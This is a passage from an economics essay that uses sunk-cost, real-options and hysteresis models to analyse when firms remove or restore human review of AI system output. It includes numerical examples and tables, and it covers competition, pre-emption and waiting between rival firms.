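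Higher volatility widens the band, but it also moves the saving across the band faster, and the second effect is stronger. For small switching costs, the width grows with the two-thirds power of volatility, while the speed grows with its square. A firm in a volatile business should therefore wait for a larger saving before it cuts review, but it will probably bring review back sooner than a firm in a stable business. If AI systems steadily improve, the saving trends upwards, and some firms will never reach the restoration threshold.

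### A temporary shock with a permanent effect

The dollar rose steeply from 1980 to 1985, and American firms lost markets at home and abroad. Most economists expected the firms to recover these markets, after a delay, once the dollar fell, but many businessmen did not. In *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) set out to show that the businessmen's view could be economically sound.

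Their model has one foreign firm that can sell in the American market. In each period it learns the exchange rate and decides whether to be in the market. Entering costs N, and staying costs a smaller amount M for marketing, distribution and the like. The exchange rate is drawn afresh each period, so today's rate says nothing about the next. Let E1 be the rate at which an outsider would just enter and E0 the rate at which an insider would just leave, and let Y be the operating profit at a given rate. Both firms compare the same two futures, in or out of the market, so the future cancels out of the comparison and

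Y(E1) − Y(E0) = N − M.

Entering costs more than staying, so E1 must be higher than E0. When the rate is between the two, the firm stays in the market if it was already there and stays out if it was not. Economists call this *hysteresis*, which here means that an effect can outlast its cause.

Baldwin and Krugman distinguish this from a lag with a thought experiment in which the exchange rate rises from between E0 and E1 to above E1, then returns to its old level and stays there forever. If imports merely responded with a lag, they would eventually fall back to their starting level, but in the model they remain higher permanently. Campbell (2020) found that large temporary movements in the real exchange rate had surprisingly persistent effects on American manufacturing.

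The same thing can happen to human review. Suppose a firm saves 1.2 by working without reviewers and would pay 2 to restore them, so that it removes them when the saving rises above 1.52 and restores them only when it falls below 0.71. A shortage of reviewers drives up their pay, the saving reaches 1.55, and the firm removes them. When pay returns to normal, the saving falls back to 1.2, which is still too high for the firm to rehire them. Another firm with the same costs and the same AI system, which opened after the shortage, still has its reviewers. Neither firm is making a mistake, and an auditor could not explain the difference from their present accounts.

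The first firm cut review because it expected the rise in pay to last, as Dixit's model assumes it will. If it had known that the shortage would end within a year, it would not have spent 4 million on a pipeline to avoid it. A temporary shock can remove review for a long time, but only if the firm expects the shock to last or the shock is large enough to pay for the switch by itself.

The band also preserves human review. If a scare about errors briefly pushes the saving below 0.71, a firm without reviewers brings them back and keeps them until the saving reaches 1.52, long after the scare has passed.

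### From one firm to an industry

Because firms differ in their costs, a whole industry may not behave as a single firm does. With thousands of firms, there might always be one about to cut review and another about to restore it. Even the smallest change in the saving would then lead some firm to act, and the industry would respond smoothly.

Baldwin and Krugman considered this objection. They first supposed that industries differ mainly in how well foreign firms can compete there, so that an industry with a higher entry trigger also has a higher exit trigger. After a large rise in the exchange rate, foreign firms are present in every industry up to some marginal one. If the rate then falls slightly, no firm leaves, because the last firm to enter is the first to leave, and it stays until the rate falls to its own exit trigger.

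The same reasoning applies to an industry in which firms have the same yearly saving but different costs. Suppose the firm with thresholds of 1.52 and 0.71 is in the middle. The lowest-cost firm has half the middle firm's costs, because its old software connects easily to an AI system, and the highest-cost firm has one and a half times the middle firm's costs. The other firms are spread evenly between these two. Halving all of a firm's costs halves both its thresholds. All firms start with reviewers, and the saving rises slowly to 1.52 and then falls.

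| Yearly saving | Firms without review as the saving rises | Firms without review as it falls from 1.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 32% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 35% |

At a saving of 1.00, 16% of firms are without review when the saving is rising and 50% when it is falling. Review returns gradually, starting only when the saving falls to about 0.71. The last firms to cut review are the first to restore it, and the cheapest firm does not restore it until the saving falls to 0.35. The share of firms without review also depends on the highest saving ever reached. Had the saving peaked at 1.25, only 32% of firms would have been without review afterwards.

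Firms also differ in how much of their cost is sunk. Baldwin and Krugman handled this by adding more groups of industries, each with a band of a different width. Groups with smaller sunk costs respond to smaller shocks, and adding groups makes the movement more complicated. They concluded that these differences soften the effect but do not average it out. A firm that can rehire a few reviewers within a week would restore review soon after the saving from automation fell, while a bank that had redesigned its whole process would wait. Someone who saw only the industry total would see a slow, partial return and could easily mistake it for a lag in every firm.

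Firms can also adjust without leaving a market. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Explaining the Recent Performance of Australia's Manufactured Exports*, describes a model in which a rise in the world price brings new firms into exporting. When the price returns to its old level, each exporter sells less, but the firms that have paid their sunk costs keep exporting. A firm without reviewers might likewise send fewer or easier cases through its automated pipeline when errors become more costly. That would reduce the harm from errors without bringing reviewers back.

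Firms' decisions may also change the conditions they all face. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, which allows for this, a large inflow of foreign capital first raises the dollar and draws foreign firms into the American market. The dollar then settles below its original level, low enough to balance trade again but too high for American firms to win back their old markets. Reviewers' pay could behave similarly. If many firms dismissed reviewers at once, the reviewers would look for other work and their pay might fall, which would reduce the saving from doing without them. Pay could fall far enough for them to find jobs elsewhere but not far enough for their old firms to rehire them.

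The shape of the industry's response makes it hard to study. Baldwin and Krugman warned that if really large shocks come once in a generation, a long run of data may show a stable relationship that breaks suddenly when the next shock arrives. Someone who had seen only the rising half of the table would predict that 16% of firms would lack review at a saving of 1.00, and would be wrong by a factor of three when the saving fell back to that level after its peak.

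### Where the model can mislead

In 1994 Dixit and Pindyck set out the theory in a book, *Investment under uncertainty*. Dias and Shackleton recall in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates* that the book begins from the claim that most major investments share three characteristics in varying degrees, the first of which is that the investor cannot fully reverse them. The exact thresholds depend on more than irreversibility, and several of the model's assumptions fit human review badly.

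The width of the band depends partly on how the saving moves. Dixit's firm faces a saving whose changes are permanent on average, so a fall today lowers the expected saving in every later year. In *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989), Baldwin studied a much broader class of processes. He found that the band tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but that the effect of volatility on its width depends on the process. For example, in the model where the exchange rate is drawn afresh each period, more volatility can shift both triggers, but the gap in profit between them stays at N − M.

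Changes in the saving from removing human review are probably partly temporary and partly lasting. A seasonal rush that doubles the cost of delay has little bearing on next year, whereas a court ruling on liability or a better AI model changes the saving for a long time. The 40% example treats all changes as permanent, so its thresholds would be different if some were temporary. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* also reports that more persistent shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave and narrow the band for marginal ones. This result implies that a firm that has long done well without reviewers should take a lasting deterioration more seriously than a temporary one. Baldwin cautioned that policy conclusions based on a single assumed process may be misleading, although he found that hysteresis persists under several changes to the basic model.

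In Dixit's model the saving cannot fall below zero, so the firm never loses more than the running cost of 1 a year, and a restoration cost of 40 is enough to rule out restoration. Real losses can be larger. If unreviewed errors cost 1 a year more than the reviewers would, the saving is −1 and the firm loses 2 a year, which is worth 80 if it continues. The firm should be willing to pay far more than 40 to bring review back. The model is therefore least reliable for the firms with the worst errors, and it overstates how long they should wait before restoring review.

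Finally, the saving in the model changes continuously, so the firm can watch it fall from 1.6 to 0.6, but accidents happen suddenly. Suppose the example firm, with thresholds of 1.52 and 0.71, has a saving of 1.6 after subtracting 0.2 a year for a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing 20. If the accident happens, the 20 is gone whatever the firm does next, so the loss should affect the decision only by changing what the firm expects.

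If the firm now puts the yearly chance at 4%, the expected loss is 0.8 a year and the saving drops to 1.0. That is still inside the band, so the firm should continue without reviewers, even if this looks bad in the week after the accident. If it puts the chance at 6%, the saving drops to 0.6 and the firm should bring them back at once. In Dixit's model, a fall that large would have taken years, so the model's average times without review are too long for a firm exposed to such accidents. The model's thresholds are also only approximate, since a firm that expects sudden large losses should probably require a larger saving before it first cuts review.

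## 1990 to 1999: whether sunk costs mean more or less review on average

A firm can use Dixit's thresholds to decide when to remove human review and when to restore it, but not to predict how many years it will spend without reviewers. Switching costs delay both decisions. In the 1990s, several economists compared the two delays in studies of hiring and of investment in machinery.

### What severance pay does to a workforce

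By the late 1980s many economists blamed part of Europe's unemployment on laws that made dismissals expensive, arguing that firms would hesitate to hire people they could not cheaply dismiss. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, examined this argument with a model of a single firm. Demand for its product fluctuates at random, some workers quit every year, and the firm pays a cost for each worker it hires or dismisses. In the model, severance pay discourages dismissals more than it discourages hiring, so average employment ends up slightly higher. An early version of this work, in Bertola's (1988) *Adjustment Costs and Dynamic Factor Demands*, reports that the size of firing costs scarcely affects average employment, although large costs make the firm slow to adjust.

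Severance discourages hiring less than dismissal because, like the restoration cost at a first cut, it is then a later payment that the firm may never make. Bertola (1991), in *Flexibility, Investment, and Growth*, has a formula for a firm whose business conditions alternate between good and bad, with a fixed probability of changing each year. The same steps work for human review. Suppose the yearly saving alternates between a high and a low level, and let p be the yearly probability that it changes. A firm should remove review each time the saving is high, and restore it each time the saving is low, only if

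high saving > w + rK + p(K + R)

low saving < w − rR − p(K + R).

The last term on each line covers the chance that conditions reverse, in which case the firm has wasted one switching cost and must pay the other. With a discount rate of 2.5% and p at 10%, another million dollars of build cost raises the saving needed to justify a cut by 0.125 million and lowers the saving below which restoration is justified by 0.100 million. Another million of restoration cost raises the threshold for a cut by 0.100 million and lowers the threshold for restoration by 0.125 million. Each cost has a larger effect on the decision that incurs it, and the difference of 0.025 million is one year's interest on the extra million.

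Severance pay for reviewers is part of K and tends to keep them in place slightly more of the time, while recruitment and training costs are part of R and tend to have the opposite effect. Bertola's *Labor Turnover Costs and Average Labor Demand* (1992) examines the case of a fully predictable future, where firing costs may raise average employment even when hiring costs reduce it.

A predictable cycle shows how this happens. Suppose the saving climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1.8 over ten years and then falls back over the next ten, while the running cost is 1 and the discount rate is 8%. If switching were free, the firm would go without review for ten years in every twenty. Waiting brings the firm no new information, so it uses the static thresholds. If its only switching cost is 2 in severance, it removes review when the saving reaches 1.16, a year later than before, and goes without review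 for nine years. If its only switching cost is 2 in recruitment and training, it restores review when the saving falls to 0.84, a year late, and goes without review for eleven years. With 1 of each, the delays cancel and the firm again goes without review for ten years.

A firm pays no severance to reviewers who resign, so one with high staff turnover can shrink its team by not replacing them, and severance then protects review less. Bentolila and Bertola listed lower attrition after the first oil shock among the causes of Europe's sluggish employment.

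Bell (1996), in *Adjustment Costs, Uncertainty and Employment Inertia*, changed one assumption of their model by letting demand jump back towards a normal level, and found that employment became considerably more persistent. A firm that expects a reviewer shortage to pass likewise has little reason to build a pipeline of new reviewers. Bell also doubted that firing costs alone explain Europe's employment record, since countries in the European Free Trade Association had firing costs at least as high and did better.

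### Machines that a firm cannot sell

Abel and Eberly (1995), in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, worked out both delays for a firm that can buy machines but never sell them. The *user cost* of a machine is the yearly return it must earn to be worth buying. A firm that cannot resell its machines demands a higher return before it buys, so it starts with fewer, which Abel and Eberly call the *user-cost effect*. In a slump, however, the firm still owns machines it bought in better years and would now like to sell. They call this the *hangover effect*.

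A firm that can resell at the purchase price keeps its stock of machines in a fixed proportion to today's demand. A firm that cannot resell keeps its stock in a smaller proportion to the highest demand it has ever had. The ratio of their expected stocks is therefore the product of two factors. The user-cost factor lies between 0.37 and 1. The hangover factor starts at 1 and grows with time towards

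1 + sigma²/(2g),

where g is the yearly growth rate of demand and sigma is its volatility. Abel and Eberly assume that g is more than half of sigma squared, so the hangover factor stays below 2.

The argument carries over to a firm with many tasks, each less profitable to automate than the one before. The number of tasks without human review takes the place of the stock of machines. If the firm can never restore review, that number depends on the highest saving so far. If switching is free, the number rises and falls with the saving. In one of Abel and Eberly's numerical cases, the firm that can never restore review ends up with more tasks without review than the firm that can switch freely, and in another it ends up with fewer. Both cases use an interest rate of 10%.

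| Growth per year | Volatility | User-cost factor | Hangover factor | Long-run ratio to free switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 9% | 42% | 0.43 | 1.98 | 0.86 |

Either effect can be larger, so sunk costs can raise or lower the long-run amount of unreviewed work. In many of Abel and Eberly's other examples, the ratio is close to 1. Extra uncertainty strengthens both effects, so it does not determine which is larger.

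The timing is clearer. A firm with no past purchases has no hangover, so only the user-cost factor applies at first. In the first case above, the firm starts with 33% fewer unreviewed tasks than it would have if switching were free, and eventually has 20% more. Irreversibility should therefore mean more human review while firms are making their first cuts, and any excess of unreviewed work should appear only after some savings have fallen.

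Faster growth lowers the long-run ratio, because if better AI systems keep raising the saving, the firm seldom wants to go back and the hangover has little effect. A higher interest rate raises the ratio, because the firm gives less weight to being stuck in later years.

Abel and Eberly also objected to the average that Bentolila and Bertola had used, which is the best guess of a firm's workforce for someone who knows today's demand but nothing of the firm's history. It differs from the expected workforce because it counts proportions. The surplus is proportionally largest in slumps, when the firm would want few workers anyway, so this average overstates the surplus. The same error is possible with human review. A firm might go without reviewers in 60% of its years, but if the extra years without reviewers have few cases, the share of cases that nobody checks would be smaller than 60%.

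### One task, from first cut to last

A single task is either with or without review, and Dixit's model gives the average time that it will spend without. Take a firm that still has reviewers, with a saving of 1.0 equal to its running cost. A saving without a trend is like a fair bet, so the chance that it ever reaches the cut threshold is 1/S_H. Each spell without review then lasts ln(S_H/S_L)/(½ sigma²) years on average, and after each restoration the chance of another cut is S_L/S_H. Adding up all the spells gives

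(2/sigma²) × ln(S_H/S_L)/(S_H − S_L) years.

With free switching, this is simply 2/sigma². The table uses a volatility of 40% and a discount rate of 8%.

| Build cost (K) | Restoration cost (R) | Cut threshold | Restoration threshold | Chance of ever cutting | Expected years without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | certain | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.60 | 47% | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.55 | 50% | 11.2 |
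| 0 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.49 | 53% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.78 | 0.08 | 36% | 16.2 |

Total switching costs of 2 reduce the time without review by 3% to 17%, and the reduction is largest when the firm pays the whole amount at the first cut. A restoration cost of 10 makes the firm less likely to remove review but increases the time without review by 30%, because the few firms that do remove it stay without reviewers for 44 years on average.

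Switching costs greatly change what individual firms do, even though the average amount of review could suggest that they hardly matter. With free switching, the firm would constantly dismiss and rehire reviewers as the saving moved around 1.0. With K and R both equal to 1, it has an even chance of never dismissing them, and if it does, it goes without them for an average of 16 years.

### The option to expand and the option to reverse

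Abel, Dixit, Eberly and Pindyck described the same tension in 1996 as a pair of options. The *option to expand* is the chance to invest later. A firm gives it up by investing now, so it discourages early investment. The *option to reverse* encourages early investment because it limits the losses after bad news.

In the two-date example, where the build cost is 100 and the later saving is either 15 or 5 a year, cutting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 29.5. The value of the option to expand depends on what the cut will cost next year. If the firm expects the build cost to rise to 143, waiting is worth only 10, the same as cutting now. If it expects a larger rise, it should cut now even if it has no rival to fear. The value of the option to reverse depends on how much of the 100 the firm could recover after bad news. It would have to recover at least 98 for cutting now to be as good as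 waiting.

Few firms could recover so much, because most of K is worth little to anyone else. Firms still make the first cut sooner when restoring review costs less, so Dixit's cut threshold fell from 1.71 to 1.47 as the restoration cost went from prohibitive to zero. A firm that keeps its reviewers' contact details and procedures therefore has a reason to dismiss the reviewers sooner.

Most investments are only partly reversible. Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal investment with costly reversibility*, considered a firm that can sell a machine only for less than it paid. The firm's user cost is higher for buying than for selling, and it trades only as much as it needs to keep the return on its last machine between the two. If the purchase and resale prices are equal, so are the user costs. *Corporate Investment Decisions with Switch Flexibility, Constraints, and Path-dependency* models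 firms that can expand, contract, pause or abandon production. Greater uncertainty delays investment when reversal is difficult and can hasten it when reversal is easy. A firm that can restore review within a week may therefore have good reason to respond to uncertainty by trying a cut in review.

### Starting before the news arrives

A firm that waits for news may be unable to act on it when it comes, because a pipeline takes time to build. Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that such a delay can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty.

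Suppose the pipeline in the two-date example takes a year to build. The firm pays 10 now for design and testing and 90 on completion, and it can abandon the project when the news arrives. The pipeline saves nothing until it is finished. The later saving averages 10 a year in all three cases below.

| Yearly saving after the news | Value of starting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 8.2 | 7.4 |
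| 15 or 5 | 24.1 | 26.4 |
| 25 or −5 | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Under certainty the firm should start at once. With moderate uncertainty it should wait, because waiting gives it an even chance of avoiding a wasted 10. With greater uncertainty it should again start at once. The firm still loses only the 10 if the news is bad, however bad it is, but good news now brings 25 a year, and a firm that has waited misses a year of those savings. In Bernanke's rule the size of the good outcome made no difference, because a firm could begin saving as soon as the news came.

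This effect is smaller in a full model than Bar-Ilan and Strange reported. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that they had confused yearly volatility with the spread of prices at the end of the delay, which affected all their numerical results. He recalculated the thresholds for a running cost of 1, a build cost of 1, no exit cost and a discount rate of 2.5%. The firm commits to the build cost when it decides to enter, pays it at the end of the delay, and can leave as soon as construction ends.

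| Volatility | Entry trigger, no delay | Entry trigger, six-year delay | Exit trigger, no delay | Exit trigger, six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 1.243 | 1.146 | 0.834 | 0.793 |
| 14% | 1.312 | 1.151 | 0.795 | 0.736 |
| 32% | 1.586 | 1.112 | 0.682 | 0.551 |
| 71% | 2.221 | 1.031 | 0.539 | 0.308 |

With a six-year delay, more uncertainty lowers the entry trigger over a wide range, but never below its level under certainty. Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported a minimum trigger of 0.960. Sødal found that at a volatility of about 13%, the trigger falls below the certainty level only if the delay exceeds twelve years. He considered such delays unlikely for an investment that costs only one year's running expenses. Software projects usually take months, so building delays give a firm little reason to hurry its first cut.

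The delay also lowers the exit trigger, from 0.834 to 0.793 at a volatility of 10%. A firm that gave up its pipeline would have to wait years for another, so it tolerates larger losses before giving it up. If a firm dismantles its pipeline when it restores review, construction time both encourages the first cut and delays restoration. A firm that keeps its pipeline in working order avoids this problem.

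### A platform that several tasks share

So far, each task has had its own build cost. In practice, a firm may pay once for a platform of data connections, security controls and monitoring that many tasks can use, then pay a smaller amount to adapt each task to it. In 1988, Dixit analysed a similar case, in which a firm first has to build a plant and can then mothball and reopen it. As Sødal explains, the firm builds only when the price is high enough to begin production immediately. The construction cost raises the price that triggers this first entry but does not affect the prices that trigger mothballing and reopening.

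Suppose a platform costs 3.6 and adapting each task costs 0.4, so the first task costs 4 in total, as in Dixit's main example. Volatility is 10%, the discount rate is 2.5%, every task has a running cost of 1, and restoring review costs nothing. Another firm instead buys a separate pipeline for each task at a cost of 1.

| Situation | Still to pay, per task | Cut threshold | Restoration threshold |
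|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pipeline for each task | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| No platform yet, one task | 4.00 | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| No platform yet, ten tasks with equal savings | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Platform already built, next task | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

The large outlay for a platform discourages a firm's first cut in review but makes later cuts come sooner. The threshold for a single first task is 1.43, slightly below Dixit's 1.47, because a firm that restores review keeps the platform and could cut again for 0.4. If the saving is 1.3, a firm with one task and no platform should keep its reviewers, while a firm that buys separate pipelines should remove them. Suppose the first firm builds the platform after its saving rises to 1.43, then considers another task with a saving of 1.2. It should remove review from that task, whereas the firm with separate pipelines should wait.

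This is consistent with the rule that past spending should not count, since only the remaining 0.4 affects the second decision. The firm would do the same if someone had given it the platform.

How much the outlay deters the first cut depends on whether the firm or each department has to justify it. A firm that considers ten similar tasks together can divide the 3.6 among them, which lowers its threshold to 1.20. If each department has to justify the whole platform out of its own savings, each will wait for 1.43, and the firm may keep reviewers on all ten tasks even though removing them together would be profitable. The 1.20 figure assumes that the ten savings rise and fall together. If they do not, the firm might start with the most profitable tasks and add the others later, so the first cut would come between 1.20 and 1.43.

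If the platform outlasts each cut, restoration is also easier to justify. The firm restores review at 0.87 instead of 0.77, because removing it again would cost only 0.4. This benefit shrinks if the platform has to be maintained whether or not a particular task uses it. In Dixit's plant model, only running costs that stop during mothballing affect the decision to close or reopen. If 0.2 of each task's yearly running cost is platform upkeep that the firm would pay anyway, the relevant running cost is 0.8. The cut threshold for a later task then falls to about 0.95 and the restoration threshold to about 0.69. Such a firm should remove review from tasks that could not cover a full share of the platform's costs, and should leave them without review through larger losses than a firm with separate pipelines would accept.

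## From 1985: what rivals do to the value of waiting

Construction delays and shared platforms can lead a firm without rivals to make its first cut in reviewers sooner. A firm with rivals also risks losing customers while it waits for better information, because a rival may cut its reviewers first and offer lower prices or faster answers. Economists began adding this risk to the theory of irreversible investment in the early 1990s.

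### The race to be first

*Pre-emption* means acting early so that a rival cannot act first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled it in 1985 for two firms that can each choose when to adopt a new technology, where the first to adopt has an advantage. Suppose the best time to lead is five years away. Either firm would gain by adopting a day before the other, the other would gain by adopting a day before that, and so on. This stops only at the date when leading is worth no more than following, so the leader adopts earlier than it would like.

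Everything in that model is predictable. Frank Smets in 1991 and Steven Grenadier in 1996 extended the race to markets with random demand, and by 2002 Grenadier considered game theory essential for understanding investment under competition. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) gives a general formula for two identical firms that can never reverse their investment, and the formula can be applied to a first cut.

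Suppose a firm gains S a year if it alone removes human review. Half of S is the savings from avoiding wages and delay, minus the cost of errors. The other half is profit from new customers who previously went without the service. If its rival later removes review too, price competition halves the first firm's profit from those customers, reducing its total gain to 0.75S. The rival gains 0.5S because it is too late to win any of the new customers.

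The formula needs the static cut threshold m = w + rK, the share a that the leader keeps after the rival follows (0.75), and the share f that the follower gets (0.5). The follower has nobody left to race, so it waits as a firm without rivals would, but for a smaller prize:

S_F = b/(b − 1) × m/f.

A dollar that arrives when the saving first reaches S_F is worth (S/S_F)^b dollars now. At any lower saving, the two roles are therefore worth

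leading: (S − m)/r − (1 − a) × (S_F/r) × (S/S_F)^b

following: (f·S_F − m)/r × (S/S_F)^b.

The first cut comes at the saving where leading and following are worth the same. For the illustrative firm at a volatility of 10%, that is 1.17, compared with 1.71 for the same firm without a rival. Competition removes most of the value of waiting, since at 1.17 leading and following are each worth 1.2 million, whereas the option to cut would be worth 8.5 million to a firm without a rival.

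| Volatility | Firm without a rival | First of two firms | Second of two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.71 | 1.17 | 3.43 |
| 20% | 2.62 | 1.39 | 5.24 |
| 40% | 5.50 | 1.89 | 11.00 |

As volatility rises, the threshold of a firm without a rival grows without limit, but the leader's threshold can never exceed m/(a − f), which is 4.4 here. Mason and Weeds found that in special cases more uncertainty even makes the leader move slightly sooner. The follower becomes very patient. At a volatility of 10%, it has only a 34% chance of ever removing review, so one firm may keep its reviewers for decades while an identical competitor has none.

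### When the leader takes its rival's customers

In this example, the customers a firm gains by cutting its reviewers are new to the market, so its rival loses nothing. If they came from the rival instead, the rival would lose 0.5S a year while it kept its reviewers. If it also cut them, it would save their wages and win back half of the lost customers, leaving it 0.25S better off than when both firms had reviewers. The firm that cut first would again end up with 0.75S.

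Setting the value of leading equal to the value of following now gives a threshold of 0.77, which is below the static threshold of 1.10 and even below the yearly running cost of 1. The leader accepts an initial loss of 0.23 million a year on a pipeline that cost 4 million because following would be just as bad. At that moment each firm is about 14 million worse off than if both could commit to keeping their reviewers forever. Neither trusts the other to wait, since the lead would be valuable if the saving later rose.

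### When firms wait for each other

Fear of a rival can also delay the first cut. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two laboratories that compete for one patent. A laboratory that starts research gains a head start, but it also gives the other a reason to start, since the patent may soon be gone. Each may therefore hold back, and both then start together, later than a laboratory without a competitor would. A single owner of both laboratories would start one earlier than this and the other later.

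Removing review could have this structure if the first cut quickly invites imitation, for example by showing that customers will accept the change. Whether firms can sustain the delay depends on how much better it is to move together than to lead and have the rival follow. In one of Mason and Weeds's numerical cases, each firm gets 80% of the stand-alone benefit if both invest together. If one invests first, the leader gets 75% once the other follows, and the follower gets 60%. With a discount rate of 5%, joint waiting is possible only if volatility exceeds about 34%.

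At a volatility of 35%, their formulas allow two outcomes. If each firm expects a race, the first one invests when the benefit reaches 1.5 times its static threshold. If each expects the other to wait, they invest together at 3.6 times that threshold, compared with 2.9 for a firm without a rival. Weeds considers joint waiting the more reasonable prediction whenever it is possible, because both firms prefer it. Rivals who doubt each other could still race.

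### Many small firms

With thousands of small firms, no firm gains a lasting lead by moving first. Each firm that removes review can charge a little less, and as more of them do so, the saving shrinks for all. John Leahy showed in 1993 that a firm that anticipates this can use the same rule as one that ignores its rivals. *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1992), citing an earlier version of his work, reports that under reasonable assumptions a firm decides correctly if it treats the price as random and ignores other firms' entry.

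A firm that ignores its rivals still cuts at the right threshold because it makes two errors that cancel. For an irreversible cut, the threshold is a saving of 1.71, which the firm values at 1.71/0.025, or 68.6. The pipeline costs 4 to build and 40 to run forever, so the cut appears to gain 24.6. The firm also values its option to wait at 24.6, so it is just willing to cut. In fact, other firms will cut whenever the saving reaches 1.71, which stops it from rising further. This cap lowers the value of the saving by 24.6, to 44, so the cut gains nothing. Waiting is also worth nothing, because the saving will never be higher, so the firm is still just willing to cut at 1.71.

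In Caballero and Pindyck's account, the threshold is high because bad conditions reduce every firm's profit in full, while entry by new firms limits the gains from good ones. Only uncertainty that all firms share raises the threshold in their model, because other firms do not respond to shocks that hit one firm alone. Doubts about a widely used AI model would therefore delay the first cut across an industry, whereas doubts about one firm's own data would not. This result depends on the strong assumption that a firm cannot tell before it invests how its own results will differ from the average.

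Competition therefore doesn't always speed up the first cut. Among many small firms, the timing stays the same, and customers receive the option's value through lower prices.

### Going back alone

These results on pre-emption and joint waiting don't cover a firm that wants to restore review, because Weeds, and Mason and Weeds, both assume that investment is permanent. In the example with the rival's customers, suppose both firms have removed review and again have equal shares of the market. Each saves 0.5S and pays the running cost of 1. If S is 1.3, each is 0.35 a year worse off than if both had reviewers. Restoring review together would be worth 14 to each firm, for a restoration cost of 2.

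A firm that restores review alone pays the same 2, gives up its saving on wages, and loses customers to the rival, which still has none of those costs. It ends up 0.65 a year worse off than when both firms had reviewers, so restoring review alone loses it 12, plus the 2. On the static test, a firm acting alone should restore review only when S falls below 0.95, although the two would gain by restoring it together at any S below 1.9. Between those figures, neither firm restores review even though both would like it back, and counting option value would make a firm acting alone wait even longer. A rule that binds both firms could solve this. So could customers who notice and prefer reviewed work, since the first firm to restore review would then gain customers.

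Sometimes one firm's return to human review helps its rivals, for instance by rebuilding public trust in the industry. Each firm would then prefer that another pay for it, and economists call this contest a *war of attrition*. In the 1980s, Ghemawat and Nalebuff, and Fudenberg and Tirole, modelled firms that each hope the other will give way first.

*Strategic entry and market leadership in a two–player real options game* (Shackleton, Tsekrekos and Wojakowski, 2002) does allow reversals. Its market has room for one firm. An idle rival can take over at any time by paying an entry cost, and the displaced firm can then pay to take the market back. The equations are Dixit's, with the rival's profit relative to the incumbent's in place of the saving. If entry costs four years of the incumbent's profit, relative profit has a volatility of 10%, and the discount rate is 2.5%, the rival should enter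 when it could earn 1.56 times what the incumbent earns. The first firm should return only when the newcomer's profit falls to 0.65 times what the first firm could earn. Entry costs and volatility affect the width of this band as they do in Dixit's model.

This suggests that review could also return when a client moves its claims handling from a supplier without reviewers to one that has them, even if no supplier changes its own practice. The band may be too wide, however, because Shackleton and colleagues solve the contest as if a single planner chose the active firm and counted the profit that the displaced firm loses. A rival acting for itself would ignore that loss and probably enter sooner.

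### Firms that share their customers' wages

Two models from 2026 describe a rivalry that works through consumer spending. Both concern AI systems that replace workers in general, not only reviewers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers spend part of their wages on its products. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole cost saving but bears only 1/N of the lost spending, which is spread over all N firms. Suppose there are seven firms, AI does a job for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. Automating a job then saves the firm 0.7 of a wage and reduces spending in the industry by 0.35 of a wage, of which the firm loses 0.05. With the integration costs that the model assumes, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, but all would earn the most if each automated 35%.

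Expectations play no part in this, because automating 65% is the best choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. Firms choose once and at the same time, so they cannot reverse their decisions in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add in their discussion that automation involves large sunk costs and is "substantially irreversible", so firms that agreed to hold back could not undo a breach by punishing it. Sunk costs therefore help the trap to last by removing the threat of punishment that might keep firms to an agreement. Integration costs still deter automation in the model, where doubling them would halve both percentages.

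In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) let firms reverse automation. A firm either employs a full team to customise and check the AI system's work, or automates and keeps a smaller team. With a full team, it earns more from each additional customer but has to pay the team even when business is slow. Each team's wages support demand for other firms, so keeping a full team is more profitable when others keep theirs. If enough firms automate, demand falls so far that automating becomes more profitable for the rest.

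In the central example, automation displaces 37.5% of a team, and the tipping point comes when 52% of firms keep full teams. If every firm has automated, a single firm that rebuilds its team loses about 1.8% of the full team's payroll each year, on top of the cost of rebuilding. If all firms rebuilt, each would gain about 1.7% a year from having a full team. Both margins are small, and both outcomes are possible only if automation displaces between about 36% and 39% of a team. Falling wages narrow that range further, and Banerjee and Wang describe their figures as illustrative. Outside that range, one arrangement is best for every firm, whatever the others do. The model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas corresponds to the case where automating is always best.

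Inside the range, firms may automate merely because they expect others to. A firm in this model can reorganise only at random moments, so it has to guess what others will do before its next chance. With a discount rate of 2.5%, an average of two years between chances and free switching, expectations alone could move the economy toward either automation or full teams whenever more than 6% of firms had full teams. If automating and rebuilding each cost 15% of a year's payroll, expectations could do this only when between 27% and 80% of firms had them. Once the two costs together exceed about two-thirds of a year's payroll, expectations can no longer decide the outcome, and firms near the tipping point keep the arrangement they have.

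Switching costs thus protect firms from a panic, because few will join a rush they might later have to pay to reverse. They also prevent a recovery based only on optimism. Outside the interval where both paths are possible, the number of teams firms already have matters more than expectations do.

### When a sunk cost becomes a reason to hurry

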